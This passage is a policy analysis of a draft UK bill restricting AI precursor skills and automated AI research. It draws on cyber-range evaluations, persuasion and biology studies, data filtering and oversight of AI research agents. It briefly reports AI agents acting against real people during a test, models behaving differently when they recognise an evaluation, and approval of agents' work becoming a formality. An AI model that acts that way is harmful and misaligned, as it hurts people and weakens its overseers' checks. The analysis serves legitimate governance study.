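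The words about execution extend the definition in the other direction. A model cannot do laboratory work by hand, but it can direct a technician, and it still acts independently if the technician merely follows instructions. It is hard to decide when the technician has done more than that. A technician who notices that a culture looks contaminated and starts again without being told has arguably taken control of a material step.

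### Cyberattack

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do. The most developed evaluations test cyberattack skills. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and instructs a model to take one over. Its range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this model, from the AI company Anthropic, became the first to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

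A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to finish.

Neither network had anyone defending it, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access. It then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Building it took five months, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every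 completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

| Range | Model | Runs that finished the range |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
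| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | All completed runs |

The Zero Energy test comes close to measuring what clause 5 describes. AISI gave the models one objective, to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, and left them to work out how (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, but clause 5 does not require that.

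The result still has limits. The range had automated protection but no human defenders. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The simulated organisation also lacked the cloud services that most real organisations rely on. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security, warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

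AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Clause 5 refers to a capability "of an AI system", so a developer might argue that the safeguards are part of the system and that a product that refuses to hack therefore lacks the capability. That argument would defeat the purpose of the clause, because anyone who stole the model, or downloaded an open-weight one, could remove the safeguards. The regulations need to specify that evaluators test the model without them.

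Officials would also have to keep replacing the tests. Besides the ranges, AISI has a set of shorter tasks and estimates how long each would take an expert. The longest would take 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the length of task at which they start to fail. If the regulations named a particular test, it could become too easy for models before the regulations were next revised.

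A high score is more informative than a low one, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Testing can also be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents acted against real people during one of them.

### Manipulation

Researchers cannot ethically test whether a model can talk people into seriously harming themselves, so the evidence concerns harmless persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56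 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They were paid to prepare and could win cash prizes.

The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours studying the AI system that had beaten them. This narrowed the gap but did not close it.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more on average than those who had a conversation unrelated to the charity. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the opinion experiments again, typically ten months later, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the conversations about the charity had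 no detectable effect on a new donation.

None of this is manipulation as clause 5 defines it, because opinions about policy are protected expression and giving to charity is not harmful. A regulator would have to infer that a model able to persuade people of these things could also persuade them to do something dangerous. That inference is reasonable for fraud, where the victim thinks the action is harmless, but weaker for self-injury, which most people would resist. The draft seems to reflect this difference, since it covers only an ability that is "not materially limited by the nature of the action". This probably excludes a model whose persuasiveness largely disappears when the action is harmful, but nobody can safely test whether a given model is like that.

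### Money

There is much less evidence about whether AI systems can acquire money. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock and set the prices. People moved the goods at its request, but under clause 5 this would not make it any less independent. The shop lost money, though a later trial with newer models went better. Because the customers were mostly Anthropic's own staff, the shop was a weak test of whether a system could support itself in an ordinary market.

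In the donation experiment, the 1,528 people who talked to Claude gave about £325 more in total than expected from the comparison group's donations. This is more than a typical GPT-6.2 Astra attack on Zero Energy costs. Clause 5 sets no minimum sum, and "services" can be cheap, so a small income might be enough. But the researchers found the participants and supplied the money, and Claude never controlled any of it. The experiment does not show that a model could find its own donors, open an account and spend the proceeds.

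The definition also seems to include systems that nobody regards as a step towards superintelligence. An investment fund's trading software can fall within clause 2's broad definition of an AI system, and it directs large sums without a person approving each trade. On a literal reading of clause 7, anyone who sets out to make that software materially better is facilitating the development of an ASI system. ControlAI almost certainly didn't intend this, and the draft needs an exception for software that can only trade.

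### High-risk technology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on dangerous technology. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them a laboratory and a list of materials but no instructions. Over eight weeks, each person worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading language models of the time, and the other half could use only the internet.

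Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have hindered people slightly or helped them a great deal.

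The trial ended in August 2025, and models have improved considerably since. It also measured how much models helped people rather than what models could do independently. The participants decided what to ask and which answers to trust, and they rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. To test the skill in clause 5, researchers would have to let a model plan the work while a technician only carried out its instructions.

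In one respect, though, the trial demanded more than clause 5 does. A system has the skill if it can "design, produce, modify or procure" a dangerous technology, so a model that produced a workable weapon design would qualify even if nobody built the weapon. Experts could judge such designs on paper, which is quicker and safer than laboratory work. But Hong and colleagues began their trial because models were already doing well on written biology tests, and they found that this ability did little to help novices succeed in the laboratory.

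### When an improvement is "material"

Under clause 13, an improvement in a skill is "material" if someone with expertise in evaluating AI would consider it a "meaningful increase" in the system's capacity, based on the evidence reasonably available at the time. The Home Secretary may name tests and thresholds that count as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, of whether an improvement is material.

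Clause 13 punishes only a failure to take the precautions, so a material improvement is not in itself an offence under that clause. But if an activity produced a material improvement, clause 8 presumes that the activity carried a substantial risk of developing, or helping to develop, an ASI system, which makes it easier to convict the developer of recklessness.

Between the two versions of Mythos Preview, the success rate on The Last Ones rose from 3 runs in 10 to 6 in 10, but with so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

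Fisher's exact test is a standard way to check. If the two versions were equally able, only luck would decide which nine of the twenty runs succeeded. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine runs from twenty, and in 62,120 of them the successes divide between the versions at least as unevenly as six to three. The probability of such a split by luck alone, called the p-value, is therefore 62,120 ÷ 167,960, or about 0.37. Scientists usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as established.

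These figures don't show that the versions were equally good, because they are also compatible with a large improvement. An evaluator who initially treated every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for each version would, after seeing the results, be about 90% confident that the later version was better, though the improvement might be too small to matter. That confidence might be enough for a regulator deciding whether to investigate, but not for a criminal court, which must be sure.

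A qualified evaluator would also look at Cooling Tower, which only the later version finished. If the earlier version had ten attempts there, as the later one did, an exact test combining the results from both ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07. The evaluator could also compare how many steps each run completed, which is more informative than whether it finished. AISI's evaluators concluded from the new results that later iterations of the same model "can also meaningfully change our estimates of frontier capabilities". A prosecutor would quote that conclusion because its wording is very close to that of clause 13.

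An expert could therefore reasonably call the improvement material, and an expert for the defence could reasonably say that the evidence was too weak. More runs would have left less room for disagreement. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed 40 to 50 runs of each version for a good chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so fifty runs of each would cost only about $30,000. The Home Secretary could set a minimum number of runs and fix the test conditions in the regulations. Fixed conditions matter because AISI found that Mythos Preview got further when it could process more text, so the effect of a larger text allowance could be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

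Some improvements are too large for any of this to matter. With results as clear as those of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, four runs of each model would give a p-value of 0.03. A qualified evaluator would be very unlikely to deny that this was a meaningful increase. The NCSC responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

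A harder problem is what to compare a model with. Clause 13 refers to an increase in "the AI system's capacity", which suits two versions of one model. But developers often train new models from scratch, and a model has no skills when training begins, so on a literal reading almost any successful training run would produce a material improvement. If officials compared each model with the developer's previous one, a company catching up with its rivals would have made a large improvement without advancing the state of the art. If they compared it with the best model already available, they would miss companies that were catching up, even though this also increases the number of organisations with dangerous systems. The draft does not specify which comparison to use.

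A developer could also proceed in steps that are each too small to count. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, judges in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, improved only modestly on cyber tests. Five such gains in a row would be meaningful, even if an expert might not call any one of them meaningful. The regulations should therefore compare each model with a fixed earlier baseline as well as with its predecessor.

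### Filtering the training data

Clause 13 requires the regulations to include three kinds of precaution. Developers must filter their training data to reduce material liable to improve a precursor skill. They must avoid rewarding such a skill during training. They must also identify and manage other abilities from which such a skill could develop.

The evidence is strongest for filtering. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents related to biological weapons. Software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The milder filter used a small language model to identify and keep harmless flagged documents in the final stage. Filtering took less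 than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on one type of test of biological knowledge that could be relevant to weapons, but they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtering withstood this training for more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards had. This matters most for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them after release.

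Even at ten times as long, the retraining took only about 17 hours on two chips. Finding suitable text may be a greater obstacle, since the collection of texts and test questions that the researchers used had cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when given it, as a web search might do. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information.

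The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the researchers stopped training them well before they could compete with other models of that size. Most of the tests used multiple-choice questions. A large model that reasons well might work out some of what the filter had removed, and these experiments could not have detected that.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. If this distinction is right, filtering suits high-risk technology much better than the other three skills. Facts about growing a particular virus appear in relatively few documents, while examples of persuasion and trade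 appear almost everywhere.

The persuasion experiments support the same conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, across human and AI persuaders. The AI systems made about 37 claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, the systems made about 12 and were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. A developer could hardly remove a model's ability to cite many facts without making it useless. Limiting the length and speed of replies might reduce the danger, but that controls how people use a finished model, whereas clause 13 concerns how developers make one.

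### Rewards and transferable abilities

The rule against rewarding a skill is clear enough when a developer trains a model directly on breaking into networks, but less clear when the developer rewards a related behaviour. For example, a model rewarded for repairing software also gets better at finding faults to exploit, and one rewarded for closing sales learns to persuade. The draft covers behaviours "contributing to proficiency" in a skill, which plausibly includes both repairing software and closing sales.

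The precaution on transferable abilities covers the same problem more generally, and programming is the most important example. Developers would like to sell models that write excellent software but cannot hack. It is uncertain whether they can build such models. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. It compared this with software engineering results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests, which imply a doubling every 4.2 months. Because the two skills are growing at nearly the same rate, they may well depend on the same underlying ability.

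That is only indirect evidence. The rates might be similar because developers deliberately trained their models on both. A better experiment would train two large models that differed only in whether their data included security material, and compare them at hacking and ordinary programming. No such experiment on a leading model appears to be public.

The Zero Energy runs give some reason for pessimism about filtering. According to Help Net Security, the models used knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography, and built or repaired their own tools. Software engineers learn these subjects for ordinary work, so a filter that removed this knowledge would produce a poor programmer. Removing only hacking manuals would leave most of it in place. Filtering might delay hacking skill, but it probably would not prevent a capable programming model from acquiring it.

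The draft requires developers to "manage" transferable abilities, not remove them. If the Home Secretary interpreted this leniently, developers would test for hacking skill as their models improved at programming, and restrict access when that skill appeared. If she interpreted it strictly, they would have to stop improving their programming models. Clause 13 also requires the burden on each developer to be proportionate to the risk. This would protect a company making accounting software, but would give much less protection to the leading developers, who have the most capable models and the most to lose.

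### The precautionary assessment

The draft requires the Home Secretary to lay a "precautionary assessment" before Parliament. The assessment must describe the threats, explain how each measure would work, and give grounds for concluding that the precautions together offer reasonable assurance and restrict no more than the threats require.

The Home Secretary could write much of this today for a rule about biological data. The threat is that a model learns how to make a pathogen, and the mechanism is to keep the relevant documents out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* provides evidence that this works in small models and does little harm to their other abilities. She would have little evidence on either point for a similar rule about hacking. The draft allows her to rely on "evidence or reasoning", so she could argue from general principles. But a narrow filter might not give reasonable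 assurance, and a broad one might restrict more than necessary.

Clause 13 requires the minister to make regulations, but forbids her to make them until she has set out grounds for thinking them adequate. If no known precaution is adequate, she cannot honestly meet both requirements. In practice, she would probably adopt the best precautions available and describe the assurance as reasonable in the circumstances. A developer could ask a court to review that judgement, but courts usually give ministers considerable latitude on technical questions of national security.

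Publishing the precautionary assessment could also help someone who wanted to give a model a dangerous skill, if it described in detail how a model could acquire one. The draft lets ministers publish only a summary of their emergency plans and put sensitive parts of the annual international report in a restricted annex, but Clause 13 has no such provision for the precautionary assessment. A restricted annex, with the full text going to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, would solve this problem. Evaluation methods written into regulations would also be public, so a developer could train a model to pass or fail a known test as required. Keeping some test questions secret would reduce this risk.

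The Home Secretary must review the assessment at least every six months. That may not be often enough, because at the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber task that a model can complete would grow about 2.4-fold in six months.

### Defenders need the same skills

The main objection to limiting these skills is that the same model can find a weakness for an attacker or for the system's owner. AISI calls AI cyber capabilities "dual use" and expects them to bring large improvements in defence. It found that defenders were already reporting significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. Similarly, vaccine researchers need much of the knowledge that someone making a biological weapon would want.

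The definition of cyberattack does not avoid this problem. It refers to "unauthorised" access, so a tester who has the owner's permission is not exercising the skill. But the law regulates the model's ability, which is the same with or without permission.

The objection is stronger because attackers may not have to obey the British rules. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If Britain restricted its own developers, an attacker could still download a foreign model not far behind the best.

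British defenders could use those models too, however. Clause 13 restricts developing AI systems in ways that improve a skill. It does not require anyone to give up a skill that a model already has, or stop a hospital from buying a foreign model to look for faults in its network. British security companies that want to adapt a model to their own work would lose more, because clause 13 also covers fine-tuning. An exemption for licensed security testing would help them, but their improved models would be just as useful to anyone who stole them, so the licence would need strict security conditions.

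Defence also depends on much besides better AI. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's Haigh advised organisations to take services off the internet if they did not need to be online, protect administrator accounts, keep tested backups and disconnect old systems they could not maintain. None of these measures requires a model that can hack, and Infosecurity Magazine reports Haigh's view that the necessary tools and standards already exist. But he also told organisations to find and fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, which a capable model would make much easier.

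Biology may allow a better compromise. A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it, so *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a company could keep the dangerous knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. A vaccine laboratory's model could then consult the database, while the public's could not. This would not work for an open-weight model, because its users could supply the information themselves. It would also help little with hacking, which depends largely on working things out rather than looking them up.

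A more fundamental reply, based on ControlAI's premise, is that a safer hospital network does not justify better hacking skill if that skill brings the country closer to a system that nobody can control. Someone who doubts that premise will think the precautions are certain to hinder defenders and that their benefit is uncertain. But even someone who accepts it should want evidence that the precautions slow dangerous development as well as useful development. There is some small-scale evidence of this for weapons biology and almost none for hacking.

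## Accelerants: automated AI research as a prohibited objective

Under clause 14, anyone who intentionally pursues automated AI research commits an offence, however careful they are, and could go to prison for life. Clause 13, by contrast, lets developers go on building models if they take the precautions it sets out. ControlAI singles out automated AI research because it could create a feedback loop. AI systems could build better systems, which would do the research better still, and progress might outrun anyone's ability to supervise it.

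### The feedback argument

The argument depends on four premises: AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, extra research work speeds up progress, each gain brings the next one sooner, and people could not supervise research at the resulting speed. The evidence is much stronger for some of these premises than for others.

AI systems already do some AI research. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), draws on three years of research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations, according to a summary by the business news site Inc. Russia. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude did the main part of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from below 1% in February. Each OpenAI researcher managed nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents (systems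 that carry out tasks over many steps) every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. But Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model, and many of these figures are the companies' own estimates.

Automating a share of research does not necessarily speed up progress in proportion. If research consisted of equal tasks done one after another, and Claude did 26% of them instantly, the work would still take 74% as long, so progress would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Automating 90% of the tasks would make it at most ten times as fast, because people would still have to do the rest. The gain could be larger in practice, because real research is less rigid and AI also helps with tasks it does not lead. But Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress.

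Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research expects much faster progress once AI systems match the best human researchers. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he reckons that fewer than a hundred people may be driving the biggest advances today, whereas a company could run thousands or millions of copies of such a system. But the copies would all need chips for their experiments. AISI accepts in its letter that shortages of compute and training data could slow progress, as could AI systems' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Transformer cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers, that puts the possible speed-up at two to twenty times, while Davidson suggests that capabilities could grow a thousandfold in a year. Even doubling the pace would halve the time available to test one model before the next arrived.

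Progress has already sped up in at least one area. AISI's February estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks was 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This is weak evidence that automated AI research caused the change, because developers were also using far more compute over that period.

The most disputed premise is that each gain brings the next one sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a feedback loop, which almost any technology has, from a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems keep speeding up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. It notes that some writers treat fully automating AI research as enough to cause this acceleration. Whether it is enough depends on elasticities, which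 measure how strongly one quantity responds to a change in another.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a laboratory has automated all its research and has a fixed number of chips. Each time its models become twice as capable, they do 1.6 times as much research per month. But each doubling requires twice as much research as the last, because the easiest ideas have already been found. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 12 × 2 ÷ 1.6 = 15 months, and the one after that almost 19. Progress slows even though no human is involved. If each doubling required only 1.3 times as much research, the second would take 9.75 months and the third about 8. Progress accelerates only if research output grows by a larger factor than the difficulty. Both factors are very uncertain for AI research, and they could change as it advances.

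The worry about supervision does not depend on this calculation. AISI warns that even partial automation is dangerous if AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check. Companies would then have to leave the checking to other AI systems, and mistakes those systems missed could affect later models. The Straits Times quotes AISI's view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Someone who doubts that AI progress will become self-sustaining could still want to regulate automated research, though they would have less reason to ban it.

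### What clauses 6 and 14 cover

Clause 6 lists many activities that count as AI research and development. They include choosing research questions and methods, building and training AI systems, producing data to improve them, designing the rewards that shape their behaviour, managing research from start to finish, and designing and manufacturing specialised AI hardware.

Clause 14 makes it an offence to engage intentionally in "activities falling within the description" of an accelerant. This wording fits awkwardly with clause 6, because an accelerant is an objective rather than an activity. A court would probably take clause 14 to cover activities aimed at the objective, whether or not they succeed. It is less clear whether the clause covers a company that buys a finished research agent and sets it to work, since the agent can already do research and the company is not trying to create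 that ability. But the company enables the agent to do research by giving it chips and permission to use them, so the clause would probably cover the company too.

Clause 7, which also applies to accelerants, rules out the defence that the work was meant to bring benefits or was an adjunct to other research. Clause 22 does give individuals, but not companies, a defence if they show that they did not intend to take part in anything that might amount to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

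A system has material autonomy only if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. An agent that runs a fixed list of experiments overnight without supervision lacks material autonomy because it has not influenced the research's aims, designs or methods. An agent that invents its own experiments also lacks it if a researcher approves each one first. The draft does not define "material stage", which could mean anything from a single experiment to a six-month programme.

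The draft also does not define the "substantial extent" to which AI systems must do the research. The Equality Act 2010 defines "substantial" as more than minor or trivial, but in *R v Golds* (2016), a case about diminished responsibility, the Supreme Court held that an impairment is not necessarily substantial just because it is more than trivial. The draft leaves open whether a court should compare the AI system's contribution with the rest of the project, with the company's research or with the whole field.

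### Five cases

Suppose a company uses a model to write most of its code from designs that people have drawn up. Writing an AI system's code is part of building it, and most of the code is surely a substantial extent, so whether clause 6 applies depends on approval. If engineers settle the design before the model starts, the company is outside the clause even if nobody reads every line. If they ask only for a faster training program and let the model choose how to achieve it, nobody has approved the method beforehand. Reviewing the code afterwards would be too late for that stage, but a review before the company uses the code in a training run might count as approval of the next stage.

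Anthropic's 26% is harder to classify. A quarter of a large company's research is more than trivial, but a court applying the stricter test might not call it substantial. Anthropic could not rely on that argument for long if it intended the share to grow, because clause 14 covers attempts as well as results. The word "supervision" creates more doubt, because it could mean that a researcher approves Claude's plan before each stage, or watches and intervenes when something looks wrong. If Anthropic did the work in Britain, the 26% could therefore be entirely lawful or largely criminal.

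Engineers have long used software to search for good training settings. An engineer might give it a range of learning rates, which control how quickly a model changes during training, and the software trains 200 small models and keeps the rate that works best. The software adapts during the search, so it probably counts as an AI system under clause 2, and it selects a setting that no person chose. If approving the range means approving every setting within it, the search is lawful, but a laboratory could then approve "any method that improves test scores" and let an AI agent choose the methods. If approving the range is not enough, ordinary tuning becomes an offence, unless the court decides that it is too small a part of research to be substantial. The clause needs a limit on how broad an approval can be.

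A chip designer might use AI to decide where to place the parts of a chip. Clause 6 covers only hardware "primarily intended" for AI, so the same software could be prohibited for an AI chip and permitted for a phone chip. Approval should be easy to prove, since manufacturing a chip is slow and expensive, and engineers would normally check the layout first. "Substantial extent" is harder to apply, because the AI system may do nearly all the layout, but layout is only one step in designing a chip and a tiny part of AI research.

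Finally, suppose a university student writes an agent that proposes changes to a small language model, tests them overnight on a single chip and decides what to try next. The agent chooses the methods while the student sleeps, so nobody approves them. It does nearly all the research in the project but an insignificant share of the world's AI research. If the court considers only the project, the student has committed one of the most serious offences in the bill.

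The student is at greater risk than a large laboratory, which can afford to employ people to approve each stage. A minimum compute threshold would exclude most such cases. It would probably have to be written into clause 6 itself, because the Home Secretary must specify automated AI research as that clause defines it.

### What a regulator would have to observe

The bill requires suppliers of compute to file returns, but nobody has to report how much AI research they have automated, so the regulator would not get regular information about it. Clause 35 requires the Home Secretary to cover accelerants, including research that might enable them, in an annual report to Parliament, but it gives her no new source of information. She would have to rely on inspections, whistle-blowers and whatever companies published.

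| Evidence | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval records | Who approved each stage, when, and what they knew | A signature does not prove that the person understood the plan |
| Logs of agents' work | Whether the agent or a person chose the methods | They may be too long to read, and an agent's account of its reasons may be wrong |
| Share of compute that agents use | How much experimental work the company has delegated | Agents may be running experiments that people designed |
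| Research speed | Whether automation is accelerating progress | Hiring more researchers could have the same effect |

Approval records are the most important of these, but clause 14 does not require anyone to keep them. A prosecutor would have to prove that nobody approved a particular stage, which would be harder if the company had no records than if it had bad ones. A duty to record each approval before the work began would solve much of this problem. The record would need to identify the approver and include the plan as the approver saw it.

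If an OpenAI researcher manages nearly six working days of agents' work each day and spends the whole day checking it, they have a little over ten minutes for each hour of that work, down from about two hours at the start of the year. Researchers also have other duties, so an inspector would have reason to ask how much of the agents' work anyone had approved in advance.

The share of compute that agents use is easier to check. If a laboratory with 50,000 chips let agents use 5,000 in January and 20,000 in June, the share would have risen from 10% to 40%, and the software that assigns chips to jobs should contain the figures. Inspectors could use the increase to decide which projects to examine, though it could not prove an offence. To measure research speed, a regulator could track how quickly a company reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed test score, so as not to mistake a larger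 training run for a better method.

A regulator that waited for new products would lag behind AI development. According to AISI's letter, companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. A model could therefore do a great deal of research before anyone outside the company tests it.

### The companies' own measures

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures that measure different things. Anthropic's index estimates the share of its research that Claude "leads", which is fairly close to the question in clause 6. But Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and leading a task is not the same as choosing its methods without approval. Anthropic also says that AI plays a significant part in more than 90% of its research, and quoting that figure instead could make the laboratory look more than three times as automated.

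OpenAI's measure of agents' work per researcher shows how much work there is to supervise, but not who decides what the agents do. OpenAI also estimates what the agents' work would cost at the prices it charges for access to its models. In September, this was about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares. If OpenAI had halved its prices, the two amounts would have been about equal, but its research would have been no less automated.

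In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI said it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, under human direction and with people setting the priorities. Such a system would lack material autonomy if people approved its methods as well as its aims. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is much closer to what clause 6 describes. If a company had publicly announced such an objective, a prosecutor would have little need for an inspection to establish it.

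People's impressions of their own productivity are a poor substitute for measurement. In a 2025 trial, METR studied 16 experienced programmers working on 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the result is a poor guide to their present effect, but the method is still useful. An independent evaluator could ask a laboratory to do a random sample of its research tasks without agents and compare the times with those for tasks done with agents. The evaluator could also check who had approved the methods for each sampled task and when.

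No such requirement exists in Britain. AISI plans to publish draft standards on the transparency of automated research, along with monitoring and risk management, but these will be voluntary. They could at least give companies a common definition, so that figures from Anthropic and OpenAI were comparable.

### Can approval become a formality?

Clause 6 relies on human approval, and companies under pressure to move quickly could turn that approval into a formality. A researcher might click "approve" two hundred times a day without reading the plans. Clause 5, which defines skills, disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but clause 6 has no such words. A defence lawyer could argue that Parliament left them out on purpose. Repeating them in clause 6 would be an easy improvement.

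The regulations could also require the approver to understand the work, see the alternatives and have the authority to refuse. Inspectors could then look for signs that approval is a formality, such as a record with no rejected plans. With the company's consent, they could also add a flawed plan to the queue and check whether anyone notices the flaw.

This would catch carelessness, but even conscientious people may not understand what they are approving. If a future system proposed a training method that no human researcher could follow, an honest approver could either refuse it, giving up much of the benefit of automation, or trust the system, which would remove the protection. ControlAI would presumably accept losing that benefit, given what it fears, but the wording of clause 6 allows approvers to trust the system.

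### Safety research and ordinary tools

Another objection is that the ban covers work intended to make AI safer. Clause 6 expressly includes evaluation methods and the design of feedback and self-correction, so a team could commit the offence by building an agent to invent new tests for dangerous behaviour and letting it refine them without approval. The ban also binds the Crown, so it would apply to AISI. That is awkward because AISI expects companies to produce more work than people can check, and automated testing is one of the few ways to keep up.

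ControlAI reasonably answers that a system able to design good experiments to find a model's faults can probably also design experiments to improve it, and that a company could describe almost any project as safety research. Researchers could still use AI freely as long as people approved each stage. These approvals would slow them down, but they would also slow work on more capable systems.

That answer works better for a large company than for AISI or a university, which could lose much of their useful output if they had to approve every stage. It also depends on the ban slowing dangerous research as much as safety research. If the dangerous work continued abroad while British evaluators followed stricter rules, the evaluators would fall further behind. An exemption for approved safety projects could help if researchers kept their agents and results secure and did not use them to train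 stronger models.

An office worker who asks a chatbot to draft a letter is not doing AI research, but the position is less certain for tools that gradually take on more decisions. A coding assistant might start by correcting errors and, after a few updates, run experiments overnight by default. The user could then come within clause 6 because a supplier had changed a setting. Clause 22 might protect an individual who had no reason to notice the change, but not the company that employed them.

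### Licensing and pacing

The alternatives to prohibition would allow some automated research and control how companies did it. ControlAI's earlier plan combined the two approaches, with three tiers of licence for powerful models and a ban on "autonomous self-improvement". That phrase suggests a system working on itself, whereas clause 6 also covers one model helping to build another, which developers are more likely to do.

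The sponsors of the American Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act say it would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. This wording treats automated research as a dangerous capability of a system, which officials could test for, but "instead of humans" is no more precise than "substantial extent". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) explains that, after a temporary pause, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Approval at deployment would come too late to control research that a model had already done inside the company. Under the proposal in the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, the new agency would monitor advanced systems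 throughout their life, which partly addresses this problem.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would rather control the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace and governments to cooperate. In a second part, published in November, he proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments, testing, audits and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

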